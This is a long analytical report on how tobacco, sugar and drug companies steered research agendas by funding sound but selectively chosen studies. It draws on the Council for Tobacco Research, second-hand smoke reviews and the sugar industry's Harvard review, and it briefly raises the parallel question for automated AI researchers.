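# How tobacco, sugar and drug companies shaped research agenda by funding sound studies, and what this implies for AI research

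## How can correct studies add up to a misleading picture?

Agenda-shaping means influencing what a scientific field concludes by influencing which questions it studies. A research agenda is the set of questions that a field, funder or laboratory chooses to study, along with their order and funding. A company that pays for research can steer an agenda towards questions whose answers suit it without falsifying any results. The best-known examples come from the tobacco industry, because lawsuits in the United States forced cigarette companies to release millions of internal letters, memos, minutes and other documents. The health researcher Bero points out in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that outsiders have no such access to most other industries. The known cases therefore depend partly on which companies were sued, and they are a poor guide to how common the practice is.

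### Who pays for research

Companies pay for most research and development. The US spent an estimated $993 billion on it in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Business paid for 75% of the total, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Two-thirds of the money went to development, which means turning existing knowledge into products and processes. In basic research, which has no particular product in view, the federal government was the largest funder at 40%, and business paid for 34%. At universities and nonprofit institutes, the federal government supplies half the funding for basic and applied research and philanthropy supplies 21%, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026). The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, attributes 73%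 of its members' research spending to business, up from 67% in 2010, but that figure appears to count research by who carries it out, not by who pays.

The share of studies that industry funds varies widely between fields and depends on which studies are counted. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies of the new drugs that the US regulator, the FDA, approved from 2016 to 2024. Industry sponsored 44.6% of the studies of drugs approved in 2016, 42.2% for 2020 and 80.4% for 2024. In China's clinical trial registry, public money supported 62% of trials between 2007 and 2020 and industry only 8%, according to *Chinese Clinical Trial Registry 13-year data collection and analysis*. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the two countries, because the Chinese ones cover registered trials in general and the American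 ones cover only drugs that won approval. The American figures do suggest that people who look up a newly approved drug will mostly find studies sponsored by industry.

None of this is scandalous in itself. A firm that wants to sell a drug has to test it, and Fabbri, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2025), who are critics of corporate influence, accept in *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* that company money has advanced many branches of science. Other funders have leanings too, and Bero remarks that public health groups are likely to stress harm when they present risks. Below, "sponsor" means any company or body that pays for a study. Some sponsors also choose the question and the design.

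### What a sound study is, and what peer review checks

In this report, a study is sound if it answers its own question correctly by the standards of its field, whether or not the question is a good one. For example, a careful survey of mould in office buildings is sound if the measurements are right, even if mould is not what makes the office workers ill. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021), a review of 68 publications on corporate influence over science, found that companies have also promoted "sound science" as a slogan and labelled unwelcome findings "junk science".

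Peer review is the main check on soundness. Before a journal publishes a manuscript, experts in the field read it and advise the editor. According to *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, the first goal is to check that the research meets the appropriate standards, so that readers can treat its findings as valid. The second is to help the authors improve the paper, and the third is to judge its originality and significance. *A Guide to an Effective Peer Review* advises reviewers to start with the paper's own research question and whether the manuscript answers it, though they should also consider whether the work adds anything new.

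Some journals deliberately leave importance out of their review criteria. PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers* list seven criteria, including that the analyses meet a high technical standard and that the data support the conclusions, but none concerns whether the question was worth answering. PeerJ's *Editorial Criteria* include the same rule: "Judge the soundness of the science, not its importance." The policy is reasonable, because editors who rank manuscripts by importance will reject true but dull results, which makes the published record worse. But it also means that a company with many competent studies on a convenient topic can expect to publish all of them. Reviewers at journals that do consider importance still judge one manuscript at a time, so their reviews don't address the questions that nobody studied.

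This process does not test coverage, which is how far a body of research includes the questions that matter for the decision at hand. A reader can judge the soundness of each paper separately, but coverage is a property of many papers together and depends on whose decision they are supposed to inform. In *Meta-research matters*, Bero (2018) makes a related point about bias, that existing tools for rating individual studies are not enough to identify how a funding source skews results.

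### Four points at which a funder can influence evidence

A sponsor can influence evidence through the research question, the study's design, its conduct and analysis, and the reporting of results. Fabbri and colleagues go through the research process in this order, and *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* contains much the same list.

Dental research shows how funders can influence which questions get studied. According to Fabbri and colleagues, internal documents from 1959 to 1971 show that the sugar industry funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up dental plaque. The laboratory work may have been competent, but it drew attention away from a simpler way to prevent decay, eating less sugar. The research was reasonably useful to a dentist looking for new treatments, but it gave a health ministry almost no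 help in deciding what to advise about sweets.

A study's design limits what it can find. A drug trial tests a drug against another treatment, called the comparator, and a company may choose one that its drug is likely to beat.

Bero then turns to how studies are conducted and analyzed, describing a study of second-hand smoke among Japanese couples. Tobacco companies paid for it to undercut an influential 1981 paper that had linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The published analysis left out data that did not support the companies' argument. One of the original Japanese investigators had kept the full data, and when he used all of it, the conclusion changed.

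Philip Morris bought a research laboratory in Germany in 1970, and the company's executives decided which of the laboratory's findings to release. The findings they withheld included evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

Tampering with the analysis or the reporting leaves something wrong in the record, either a false result or a hole where a result should be. Other scientists can sometimes catch it by going back to the data, as happened in Japan. The choice of question and the choice of design can leave every published result true, and those two are the subject here. (A design can also be plain bad, in which case the study is not sound. The harder problem is a legitimate design that happens to favour the sponsor.)

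Real sponsors mixed the four. In 1988 three US tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research. Of the projects that went through its scientific peer review, Bero reports, 70% examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Company executives picked a second group of projects themselves. Almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke, but most measured how much of it people breathe in rather than its health effects. These were all choices of question, but the center also paid for a study of building ventilation in which, a congressional subcommittee found, someone had altered and fabricated data. This makes it hard to say how much of any later confusion came from the choice of topics alone. Legg and colleagues sort corporate tactics into 19 strategies, and only about four of them concern what scientists study or how they design the work. The others include attacking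 critics, hiding the source of the money and lobbying over standards of evidence.

### An invented example

The choice of question can mislead even without the other tactics, as a hypothetical disease illustrates. One cause accounts for 80% of cases, and four minor causes account for 5% each. A sponsor whose product is responsible for the main cause funds 40 studies of the minor causes, ten on each. Everyone else together funds five studies of the main cause. All 45 studies are sound, and their results are true.

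| | Share of cases | Sponsor's studies | Other studies | Share of all studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | 80% | 0 | 5 | 11% |
| Four minor causes together | 20% | 40 | 0 | 89% |

So 40 of the 45 studies (89%) concern minor causes that together account for 20% of the cases. Each minor cause has twice as many papers as the main one but a sixteenth as many patients, which works out to 32 times as many papers per patient. A fact-checker who read all 45 studies would find nothing to retract.

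Whether the 45 papers mislead readers depends on how they read them. The few who read them all and add up the shares will get the right answer, because the five studies of the main cause report its size correctly. A reader who picks five papers at random has a 54% chance of picking none on the main cause, and one who picks ten still has a 27% chance. A journalist who counts papers might truthfully write that scientists have identified five causes and that most current research concerns four of them.

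The 89% is not necessarily a fault, because studies need not follow cases in strict proportion, with 36 on the main cause and nine on the rest. Five good studies may be enough to settle a question, and a sixth would then waste money. A minor cause may also be easy to remove when the main one is not. The harm is clearest when the five studies leave doubt about the main cause that the other 40 teams could have resolved.

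Actual research portfolios can be lopsided in a similar way. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises an analysis of projects sponsored by the food industry, which found that 40% focused on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed food. Unlike the figures for the invented disease, these percentages come without any measure of how much each factor contributes to obesity or diabetes, so on their own they do not show what a better balance would be.

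### Intent, agenda and conclusions

If the 45 studies were real, accusing their sponsor of misleading the public would mean claiming that the sponsor intended to shape the research agenda, that the agenda changed, and that conclusions or policy changed as a result. An accuser could easily prove one of these claims and assume the other two.

The best evidence of intent comes from internal documents. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the tobacco industry's trade association that its long-run answer to public worry about passive smoking was to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that passive smoking is harmless. This is about as direct as such evidence gets, but it doesn't show that companies decided to follow the advice. A research agenda can also be distorted without any such plan, because a firm that studies only its own products will leave gaps even if it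 doesn't intend to mislead.

To show that funding changed the agenda, we need to know what scientists would have studied without the money. In the invented case, the sponsor may have paid 40 teams that were already working on minor causes, or it may have drawn them away from the main one, and the finished papers would look the same either way. Researchers disagree about how often sponsors draw scientists away. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that some analyses found that ties with industry skew university research towards private needs, while others found no significant skew. Nearly all of this work consists of surveys, interviews and case studies. Scientists who answer a survey may not notice what has influenced their own choices, which weakens the findings of no skew. Case studies can overstate the problem, because people tend to write them up where something went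 wrong.

Industry funding can change what gets studied without changing what regulators conclude, as happened with second-hand smoke. In 1992, while the Center for Indoor Air Research was funding projects on other pollutants, the US Environmental Protection Agency classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen. The industry did hurt the assessment by other means. Bero thinks the volume of the industry's comments probably delayed the report, and industry lawyers later challenged the assessment successfully in court on procedural grounds.

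Three cases are documented well enough to test the claims one at a time. In 1954 US cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research ("the council"), which gave grants to scientists for decades. The US sugar industry paid for research on diet and heart disease, including a review published in 1967. Drug companies pay for and design many of the trials of their own products, including choosing what the drug is compared against.

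A related question now arises about automated researchers, meaning AI systems that carry out research tasks and, in some proposals, also choose them. If people could verify every result such a system produced, by review, replication or proof, what would they learn about the questions it never took up?

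## Was the tobacco-funded research sound, and did it address smoking?

The fullest defence of the council's research came from Harmon McAllister, a biochemist who joined its staff in 1983 and became its last scientific director. He made it in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his written testimony for the cigarette companies in the US government's racketeering suit against them. He was still a part-time consultant to the council when he testified, so he was not neutral. But he had spent years reading its grant files, and his main figures are counts that the government's lawyers could check.

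### The case for the research

The council gave most of its money as grants to university scientists, and a board of outside scientists ranked the applications. McAllister knew of at least 6,400 publications that credited the council's support, the vast majority of them in peer-reviewed journals. More than half of the publications also credited a government agency or a public health organisation, most often the US National Institutes of Health, so other funders with their own reviewers had also chosen to fund many of the same scientists. Of roughly 1,200 grantees, at least 35 were members of the National Academy of Sciences and seven won a Nobel Prize.

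Some of the results were unfavourable to the companies. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Croninger reported that painting condensed cigarette smoke on the shaved backs of mice produced tumours. The council paid two researchers in Buffalo, Bock and Moore, to repeat the experiment. After several failures they succeeded in 1958 and called the condensate a weak carcinogen on mouse skin. In 1968 two other grantees, Lombard and Huyck, linked cigarettes to lung cancer in women. Aaron Janoff and James Travis, whom the council supported in the 1970s and early 1980s, worked out what became the leading explanation of how smoke causes emphysema. A council grant also helped keep the Framingham Heart Study going in 1971, after the federal government cut its funding.

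Health officials used this work. In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and its report cited 38 publications from council-funded research. Later Surgeon General's reports, up to 1994, cited such work about 450 times. When the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, the evidence it cited included 114 publications from research the tobacco companies had funded through the council.

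This evidence is enough to show that the grant programme's research was generally sound, though not that each of the 6,400 papers was. The critics quoted below complain about the research's relevance, the role of lawyers and the publicity, but rarely claim that the grantees' results were wrong.

The prizes and the citations are both weaker evidence than they look. Stanley Cohen won his prize in 1986, and the council's money began to reach him in 1987. Louis Ignarro shared the 1998 prize, a year after his first council grant began. The council evidently chose good scientists, but its money can't have had much to do with these two prizes. As for the citations, even if each of the 450 was to a different paper, they would cover only about 7% of the 6,400 publications. That low share does not discredit the research, because some of the papers came out after 1994, and any large programme of basic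 biology would produce many papers of no use to a report on smoking. But a few hundred relevant papers can easily be taken as representative of several thousand others.

### How much of it was about tobacco?

McAllister described work by eight or nine grantees when asked for examples of the basic research the council funded after he arrived. Avram Hershko studied how cells tag unwanted proteins for destruction. Stephen Sturley worked on a protein in "bad" cholesterol that rises more in smokers than in non-smokers after a fatty meal. Eric Tang helped identify how benzo-a-pyrene, a chemical in cigarette smoke, disables a gene that protects against tumours. The lawyer then asked whether any of this research had used tobacco or tobacco smoke in the laboratory, and McAllister said no.

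McAllister thought all of the council's research was relevant nonetheless. He believed that by the mid-1980s scientists knew the constituents of smoke fairly well and could learn most from experiments on the diseases themselves. His predecessor, James Glenn, had told a congressional subcommittee in 1994 that no more than 10% of the council's grants had anything to do with smoking or tobacco. McAllister took this to mean that few grants by then paid for experiments with smoke or comparisons of smokers with non-smokers, because scientists had done that work decades before.

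His "no" covers only the examples he had just listed, but the council's earlier work did address smoking. Besides the mouse-painting experiments, it spent nearly $12 million from about 1970 to 1981 on contracts with Microbiological Associates, a commercial laboratory that made mice inhale smoke. Mice in a smoky chamber buried their noses in their fur, and a tube in the airway injured them, so the laboratory eventually used a harness with a rubber cup over each mouse's nose. The mice that breathed smoke did not develop significantly more lung cancer than the others, and the council gave up looking for an animal model of the disease.

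McAllister defended the turn to basic biology by pointing to the Surgeon General's 1982 report, which also gave such animal experiments a low priority. But the report did so because rats, hamsters and baboons do not inhale as deeply as people do, and because smokers had already supplied compelling evidence through an "experiment" on themselves. The council's advisers dropped the animal work because the mice had not developed the cancers. Unlike the Surgeon General, they did not start from the view that the main question had been answered.

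There is a fair argument for the council's later research. If the main question really was settled, another study of whether smoking causes lung cancer would have added little, and work on oncogenes (genes that can drive a cell towards cancer) may well have been a better use of the money. But other questions about smoking remained, such as how to help people quit and how to make cigarettes less harmful or less addictive. The council did pay for research on how nicotine acts on the brain, including its reward circuits, but product development was outside its remit. McAllister also said that working out how the findings would serve public health was not central to the council's mission. A cell biologist could learn much more from its publications than a health department planning a campaign against smoking could.

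### What the companies wrote in private

In the 1960s and 1970s, several company executives and scientists complained in memos that the council's research had little to do with smoking or with the scientific problems the industry faced. McAllister named Addison Yeaman of Brown & Williamson as the most prolific critic among the executives and Helmut Wakeham of Philip Morris among the scientists. He thought the critics had mostly judged grants by their titles. Yeaman retracted his criticism in 1975, saying he had been "a very glib critic", but he was by then the council's new chairman and could hardly have said otherwise.

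The complaints show that people inside the industry saw a gap between what anyone would expect a tobacco research council to study and the research it funded. They are also evidence against a tightly coordinated scheme, because executives with full control over the research would not have needed to complain about it. Some objected to the findings instead, and in 1977 the president of American Tobacco complained that contracts for research such as the mouse experiments compromised the council's objectivity.

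John Craighead, a pathologist at the University of Vermont, sat on the council's advisory board in 1976 and 1977. In the 1990s he testified that he had resigned because the council put too much emphasis on the basic causes of disease and too little on tobacco itself. His letter of October 1977 gave other commitments as the reason, and he later asked about rejoining. People often leave boards with a polite excuse, so the letter doesn't refute him, but his account relies on his memory of events some 15 or 20 years earlier.

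In the most quoted document, a letter of 31 March 1980, the Philip Morris scientist Robert Seligman gave Alexander Spears of the rival company Lorillard a list of three "subjects to be avoided". McAllister replied that, as far as he could determine, the council never received the letter, and that it funded work on all three subjects anyway.

| Subject to be avoided | Council-funded work that McAllister cited |
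|---|---|
| New tests for whether a substance causes cancer | Work on sensitive new laboratory tests by William Benedict in California; research on tumour markers at Yale, funded through 1983 |
| Attempts to relate human disease to smoking | Janoff and Travis on emphysema; studies in the 1980s of DNA damage and of hormones in women who smoke |
| Experiments that need large doses of a carcinogen to show smoking's added effect | Mouse experiments from 1977 to 1981, which the advisory board then chose not to continue |

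The table supports him on the second subject, where funding clearly continued. The dates for the other subjects support him less well. The board's executive committee voted on 20 June 1980, less than three months after the letter, to let the last large contract for mouse inhalation expire. The experiments with added carcinogens ended in 1981, as did Benedict's grant for testing the separate components of smoke. McAllister had a scientific reason for each decision he explained. The inhalation studies had not produced significant results, and the doses of added carcinogen were so high that nobody could tell what the smoke contributed.

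Something similar had happened two years earlier. In January 1978 Thomas Osdene of Philip Morris recommended that the council stop its human studies of an enzyme called AHH, which some researchers hoped would show who was most susceptible to cancer. In March the council sponsored a conference on AHH that the advisory board's chairman called the "worst scientific meeting I have ever attended", and in April the board made the subject a low priority. The board may have been following the companies' wishes or responding to disappointing science. The dates fit both explanations, and we would expect to find a written scientific reason in either case. McAllister's best argument against company control is that company lawyers and scientists had also wanted to block a number of studies at Microbiological Associates, and the council funded all or nearly all of them. On this evidence the companies did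 not dictate the grant programme, but we can't rule out that they had some influence on it.

### The 2006 judgment

In 1999 the US government sued the tobacco manufacturers and their trade bodies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed at organised crime. It alleged that they had fraudulently misled Americans for decades about smoking and second-hand smoke (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, 2006). After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in 2006. In a later opinion in the same case, she recalled more than 4,000 findings of fact and "overwhelming evidence" of an illegal enterprise (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2016).

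In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006) held that the companies had devised a scheme to defraud consumers in most, but not all, of the areas the government alleged. She found that they had falsely denied, distorted and minimised the harm from smoking, and that before 1964 they had recognised the growing evidence of that harm internally. The crimes underlying the racketeering charge were mail and wire fraud, and paying a biochemist to study cell division is neither. The council's grants were relevant to the case because of what the companies told the public about them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Post-Trial Brief of the United States of America* covers this part of the alleged fraud under the heading "The myth of independent research".

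Her findings did go beyond statements to the press. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009), a post on a legal blog, reproduces a finding that various defendants at various times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. She also separated the council's ordinary research activities from joint research that, in her words, the defendants' executives and lawyers "directed". The joint research included the council's "Special Projects". From about 1966 the council handled about $18 million for some 120 of these projects, which the advisory board did not review. According to McAllister, the companies' general counsels had to approve each project after the scientific director had approved it. He stressed, correctly, that the projects came to just under 6% of what the council spent on its main programme, but cigarette company lawyers are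 poorly suited to reviewing biology, whatever the budget.

In 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability and sent the case back for the judge to dismiss the trade organisations (*United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, 2009). These included the council, which had dissolved in 1998. In 2010 the Supreme Court declined the manufacturers' request to hear the case.

This makes the case a narrower precedent on agenda-shaping than its reputation suggests. The government would have had much less to use against a company that funded the same grants but described them accurately and made no false claims about its product.

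### What the companies did with the research

The simplest use of the research was to keep open the question of whether smoking caused disease. In its 1964–65 annual report, after the Surgeon General's committee had reached its conclusion, the council offered three possible explanations for any link between smoking and a disease. Smoking might be a cause, it might be a sign of inborn traits that lead to both the habit and the disease, or the link might be a statistical accident. The council claimed that nobody knew which was right "in the case of any disease", so it had little choice but to pursue studies suggested by each possibility. This misstated what scientists knew about lung cancer in 1965, but the grants made it look reasonable. A competent study of heredity in twins can be true and still help persuade readers that heredity, rather than smoking, might explain the disease.

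The council's scientists had argued along these lines in 1960, when the advisory board wrote that it wanted to know why the overwhelming majority of heavy smokers do not get lung cancer. Biologists still find that question interesting, but it is also convenient for cigarette companies because it draws attention to the smokers who stayed well.

The companies also benefited from the grantees' respectable names. The annual reports listed the grantees with their universities, and any grantee could truthfully say that no company had told them what to find. The companies also used these names in their defence at trial. McAllister's testimony, which they submitted, includes pages about Harvard, Yale, the Nobel Prize and the Lasker Award, none of which bears on whether the companies lied about lung cancer.

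The most direct use of the funding was to support witnesses. Kessler wrote, in a passage of the opinion reprinted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, that the industry's lawyers told scientists what research they should and should not undertake. She wrote that they also subsidised friendly witnesses with grants from the council and from the Center for Indoor Air Research, paid them enormous fees and often hid the connection. The Special Projects made some of this easier to hide because the council left them out of its annual reports. The council asked the scientists to acknowledge the money in a set form of words, but McAllister conceded that they did so inconsistently and that some papers did not mention the council at all.

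### Second-hand smoke

By the 1980s the companies faced a new problem, because smoke that harms bystanders gives governments a reason to ban smoking at work and in restaurants. The Center for Indoor Air Research funded some projects through peer review and others that tobacco company executives chose. *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict of Interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) used this split as something close to a natural comparison.

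The executives' projects were more often about second-hand smoke, as the first section described. Barnes and Bero found that they were also more likely to support the industry's position and to go to investigators who had worked with the industry before. So one track produced respectable work on other things in indoor air, while the executives' track produced material that companies could use in arguments about tobacco. The comparison doesn't show that the executives' money changed anyone's results, because the executives could have got the results they wanted by choosing scientists whose views they already knew.

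Barnes and Bero then turned to review articles, which matter more to a busy reader than any single study. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998) covered 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Two trained raters scored the quality of the reviews without knowing the hypotheses or who had written the reviews. The researchers separately classed authors as linked to the industry if they were known to have taken its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

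| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No known link | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Among reviews by authors linked to the tobacco industry, 29 reached a reassuring conclusion and 2 concluded that passive smoking was harmful. Among the other reviews, the counts were 10 and 65, which gives an odds ratio of about 94. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero got 88, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 476. The interval is so wide because only two linked reviews found harm, but even its lower end is very large for this kind of research. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion, so reading only peer-reviewed or high-quality reviews would not have avoided the problem.

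A link this strong does not show whether the money changed reviewers' conclusions, because companies could have paid people who were already sceptical. Some of the 29 authors would probably have written the same review without the money. For someone reading the literature in 1995, the difference hardly mattered. Authors with ties to the industry wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that found no harm. Without any reviews by authors with such ties, 65 reviews would have found harm and 10 would have found none, instead of 67 and 39.

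Bero later went further in her chapter for the European Environment Agency, concluding that lawyers and executives, not scientists, had controlled the design, conduct and dissemination of the industry's research. That description fits the Special Projects and the executives' track at the indoor-air center well, but it fits a council grant to Hershko poorly.

In the 16 Cities Study, funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research, Jenkins and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had non-smokers in 16 US cities wear personal air samplers. They reported in 1996 that people were exposed to more second-hand smoke at home than at work. Tobacco companies cited this result to argue against workplace smoking bans. In *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study of Secondhand Tobacco Smoke* (2006), Barnes, Hammond and Glantz examined the original data and internal industry documents, and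 argued that the data did not support the stated conclusion.

Comparing an average home to an average workplace is misleading because many offices already confined smoking to a few rooms by the 1990s, and including them lowers the workplace average. That average is a poor guide to exposure in a bar or factory where anyone may smoke anywhere, and a ban would change those places most. It would also be strange to count low exposure in offices with restrictions as evidence that restrictions are unnecessary. If the critics are right, the study drew a faulty inference from its data and so fails this report's test of soundness. Other scientists were able to check the study, although the challenge took ten years to appear.

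### From the council to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new body called the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first president was Derek Yach, who had helped lead the World Health Organization's work on tobacco control. The WHO said it would not work with the foundation and urged governments not to either.

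Nobody involved in the foundation denied that smoking kills, which was an important difference from the council. The foundation's stated aim was to end smoking within a generation, partly by moving smokers to less harmful products. Philip Morris International was by then selling IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, so the company had a commercial interest in the foundation's central question. The question is still a good one, and many public health researchers with no industry money study whether e-cigarettes help people quit. The worry is that switching products get a disproportionate share of the research, because a company has every reason to pay for studies of them and very little reason to pay for research on taxes, plain packaging or quitting nicotine altogether. Legg and colleagues examined the foundation's tax return for 2018 and found that it had spent more on communications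 (about $7.6 million) than on research grants (about $6.5 million).

In 2023 the foundation took a final grant of $122.5 million from Philip Morris International and ended the relationship. It renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and said it would accept no more money from the industry. This removes the company's future leverage but not the effect of its original choice of field, and the renamed foundation started out with the company's money.

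Companies also fund nicotine research directly because, like drug companies, they need the FDA's permission to sell a new product in the United States and must supply the evidence. In 2021 the e-cigarette maker Juul paid $51,000 for a whole issue of the *American Journal of Health Behavior*, which carried 11 studies that the company had funded. Juul's role was public, but readers of the papers still could not tell which e-cigarette studies the company had chosen not to commission.

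Researchers are also still using the older archive. In a July 2026 paper listed in the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *Tobacco Industry Influence Bibliography*, Han, Crosbie and colleagues searched the industry's documents for evidence of its influence on breast cancer research, policy and public opinion.

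## What did the sugar industry pay for, and did it change heart-disease science?

Robert Hockett was the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, which the US sugar industry set up in 1943 to pay for research. In 1954 the cigarette companies' new council hired him as its associate scientific director. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, suggest that this put him in a position to teach tobacco companies how to manipulate science. They may be right, but their evidence is his job history, and the council might have hired him only for his experience running a grant programme.

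From the start, the sugar foundation funded research "to protect the existing markets for sugar and to produce new ones", according to *Private Interests and the Start of Fluoride-Supplemented High-Carbohydrate Nutritional Guidelines*. Hockett reported that prevailing opinion blamed sugar for tooth decay, obesity, diabetes and the "diseases of civilisation". He was most concerned about tooth decay. He thought the charge about diseases of civilisation was vague enough for researchers to explore the opposite hypothesis, that sugar protected people from them.

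### The Harvard review

In 1954 Henry Hass, the sugar foundation's president, told a society of sugar-beet technologists that leading nutritionists were connecting fatty diets with cholesterol and heart trouble. Americans got about 40% of their calories from fat, and he thought they ought to get 20%. If carbohydrates made up the difference and sugar kept its share of the carbohydrate market, Americans would eat over a third more sugar per head. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) begins with this speech as evidence that the industry expected to profit from low-fat diets. Hass also expected the change to improve people's health, and he was repeating what nutritionists had told him.

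Kearns, a former dentist, found the industry's papers in university archives. She and her colleagues analysed more than 340 documents, totalling 1,582 pages, according to UCSF's press release *sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus* (2016). Most of what follows about Harvard comes from the foundation's correspondence with D. Mark Hegsted, a nutrition scientist there.

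By the early 1960s some researchers suspected that sugar caused heart disease. The best known was John Yudkin, a British physiologist who argued that population studies implicated fat less clearly than its critics claimed. In December 1964 John Hickson, the foundation's head of research, proposed a programme to counter Yudkin and others. Specialists would look for weak points in the hostile studies and repeat the experiments with corrections. "Then we can publish the data and refute our detractors," Hickson wrote. It is normal to repeat flawed experiments, but he had decided what the results would be before anyone had done the work.

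In June 1965, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published new research linking sugar with heart disease, and on 11 July the *New York Herald Tribune* gave it a full page. Two days later the foundation's executive committee approved Project 226, a review of the literature by Hegsted and his colleague Robert McGandy. Fredrick Stare, who headed Harvard's nutrition department and had recently joined the foundation's scientific advisory board, was to oversee it. The foundation eventually paid $6,500, or about $49,000 in 2016 money.

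Hickson was involved from the beginning. He told Hegsted that the foundation was interested in claims that sugar was especially harmful, and that he would be disappointed if these got lost in a general review. He supplied articles for the review, including some critical of sugar. In April 1966 Hegsted explained a delay by saying that a group in Iowa kept publishing on sugar, and that he and his co-authors had to rework a section "in rebuttal" each time. Hickson asked for drafts and received them, and before publication he told Hegsted that the review was "quite what we had in mind". Kearns and her colleagues found no direct evidence that the foundation wrote or changed any of the text, and acknowledge that the evidence that it influenced the content is circumstantial.

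The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in two parts in 1967. McGandy, Hegsted and Stare concluded that there was "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent coronary heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat, the kind in butter and beef, with polyunsaturated fat. They did not tell readers that the sugar industry had paid for the review, as MPR News reported in *50 years ago, sugar industry quietly paid scientists* (2016).

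The main charge against the review is that its authors judged evidence on sugar more harshly than evidence on fat. Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* gives examples. They discounted population studies that implicated sugar, on the ground that too many other things differ between populations, but relied on the same kind of study for fat. They set aside a rat experiment because people rarely eat such sugary diets, and an experiment in which people ate less sugar and more vegetables because they considered the change impractical. Marion Nestle (2016), a nutrition scholar who wrote a commentary on the discovery, reproduced a figure from the review that summarised population studies linking both sugar and fat with heart disease.

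A fair reviewer could still have blamed fat. By 1967 there was more research on fat than on sugar, and the evidence against fat could have been stronger overall even if some of the studies had the same faults as the sugar studies. But a reviewer who counts a fault against the sugar studies and ignores it in the fat studies has not established what the literature as a whole shows. If Kearns and her colleagues have described the review correctly, it was not sound, even if its advice about fat was good.

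### The rat study that stopped

Hickson seems to have been curious about sugar as well as protective of it. In 1965 he wrote to Hegsted about conflicting trial results. Several earlier trials had found that sugar and starch affected blood cholesterol differently, but one by Hegsted's group had not. Hickson wondered whether gut bacteria, which handle the two foods differently, explained the conflict.

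In 1968 the foundation paid W.F.R. Pover, a biochemist at the University of Birmingham in England, to investigate this using rats raised in isolators so that they had almost no bacteria. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies*, reconstructed the study, which the foundation called Project 259, from its reports. If sugar raised the level of fat in the blood of ordinary rats but not of germ-free ones, then bacteria were probably part of the reason. The foundation evidently considered rat experiments useful for studying sugar, although the Harvard researchers had just argued in the review it paid for that animal experiments revealed little about sugar and heart disease.

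Delays in getting equipment held up the main experiment, but a preliminary one unexpectedly showed that the urine of rats on ordinary feed contained more of a substance that inhibits the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats fed sugar. Other researchers had associated high levels of this enzyme with bladder cancer. In August 1970 Pover reported that, in the main experiment, triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, had fallen sharply in germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet. He now wanted to give the same rats bacteria and see whether their triglycerides rose, which he expected to take about 18 weeks.

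Pover's funding was due to end in September. The foundation had paid him $29,304 over 27 months, and Kearns and her colleagues estimate that he needed 12 more weeks of support. On 10 September Hickson told industry executives that the value of the project was "nil", and the foundation did not extend the grant. Pover hoped to find money elsewhere, but Kearns and her colleagues found no published results.

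They infer that the industry cut off a study whose results were becoming unfavourable to it. If the research had been completed and published, it would have supported the view that sugar raises triglycerides more than starch does. The cancer finding could have been worse for business, because US law since 1958 had barred foods that caused cancer in animals from the list of those generally recognised as safe. In October 1969 the FDA took cyclamate, a rival sweetener, off that list after rats developed bladder tumours.

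The Sugar Association, the industry's US trade body, gave a different explanation in 2017. It said the study was late and over budget, that the foundation was reorganising, and that another funder had been expected to take over. Some of this fits what Kearns and her colleagues found. Equipment arrived late, the foundation had already extended the grant once, and Hickson rated the project during a wider assessment of the foundation's research. He may have called it worthless because it was bad for sugar, because it was late, or because it had little practical use. Funders often stop overdue projects, so we can't tell which from the timing.

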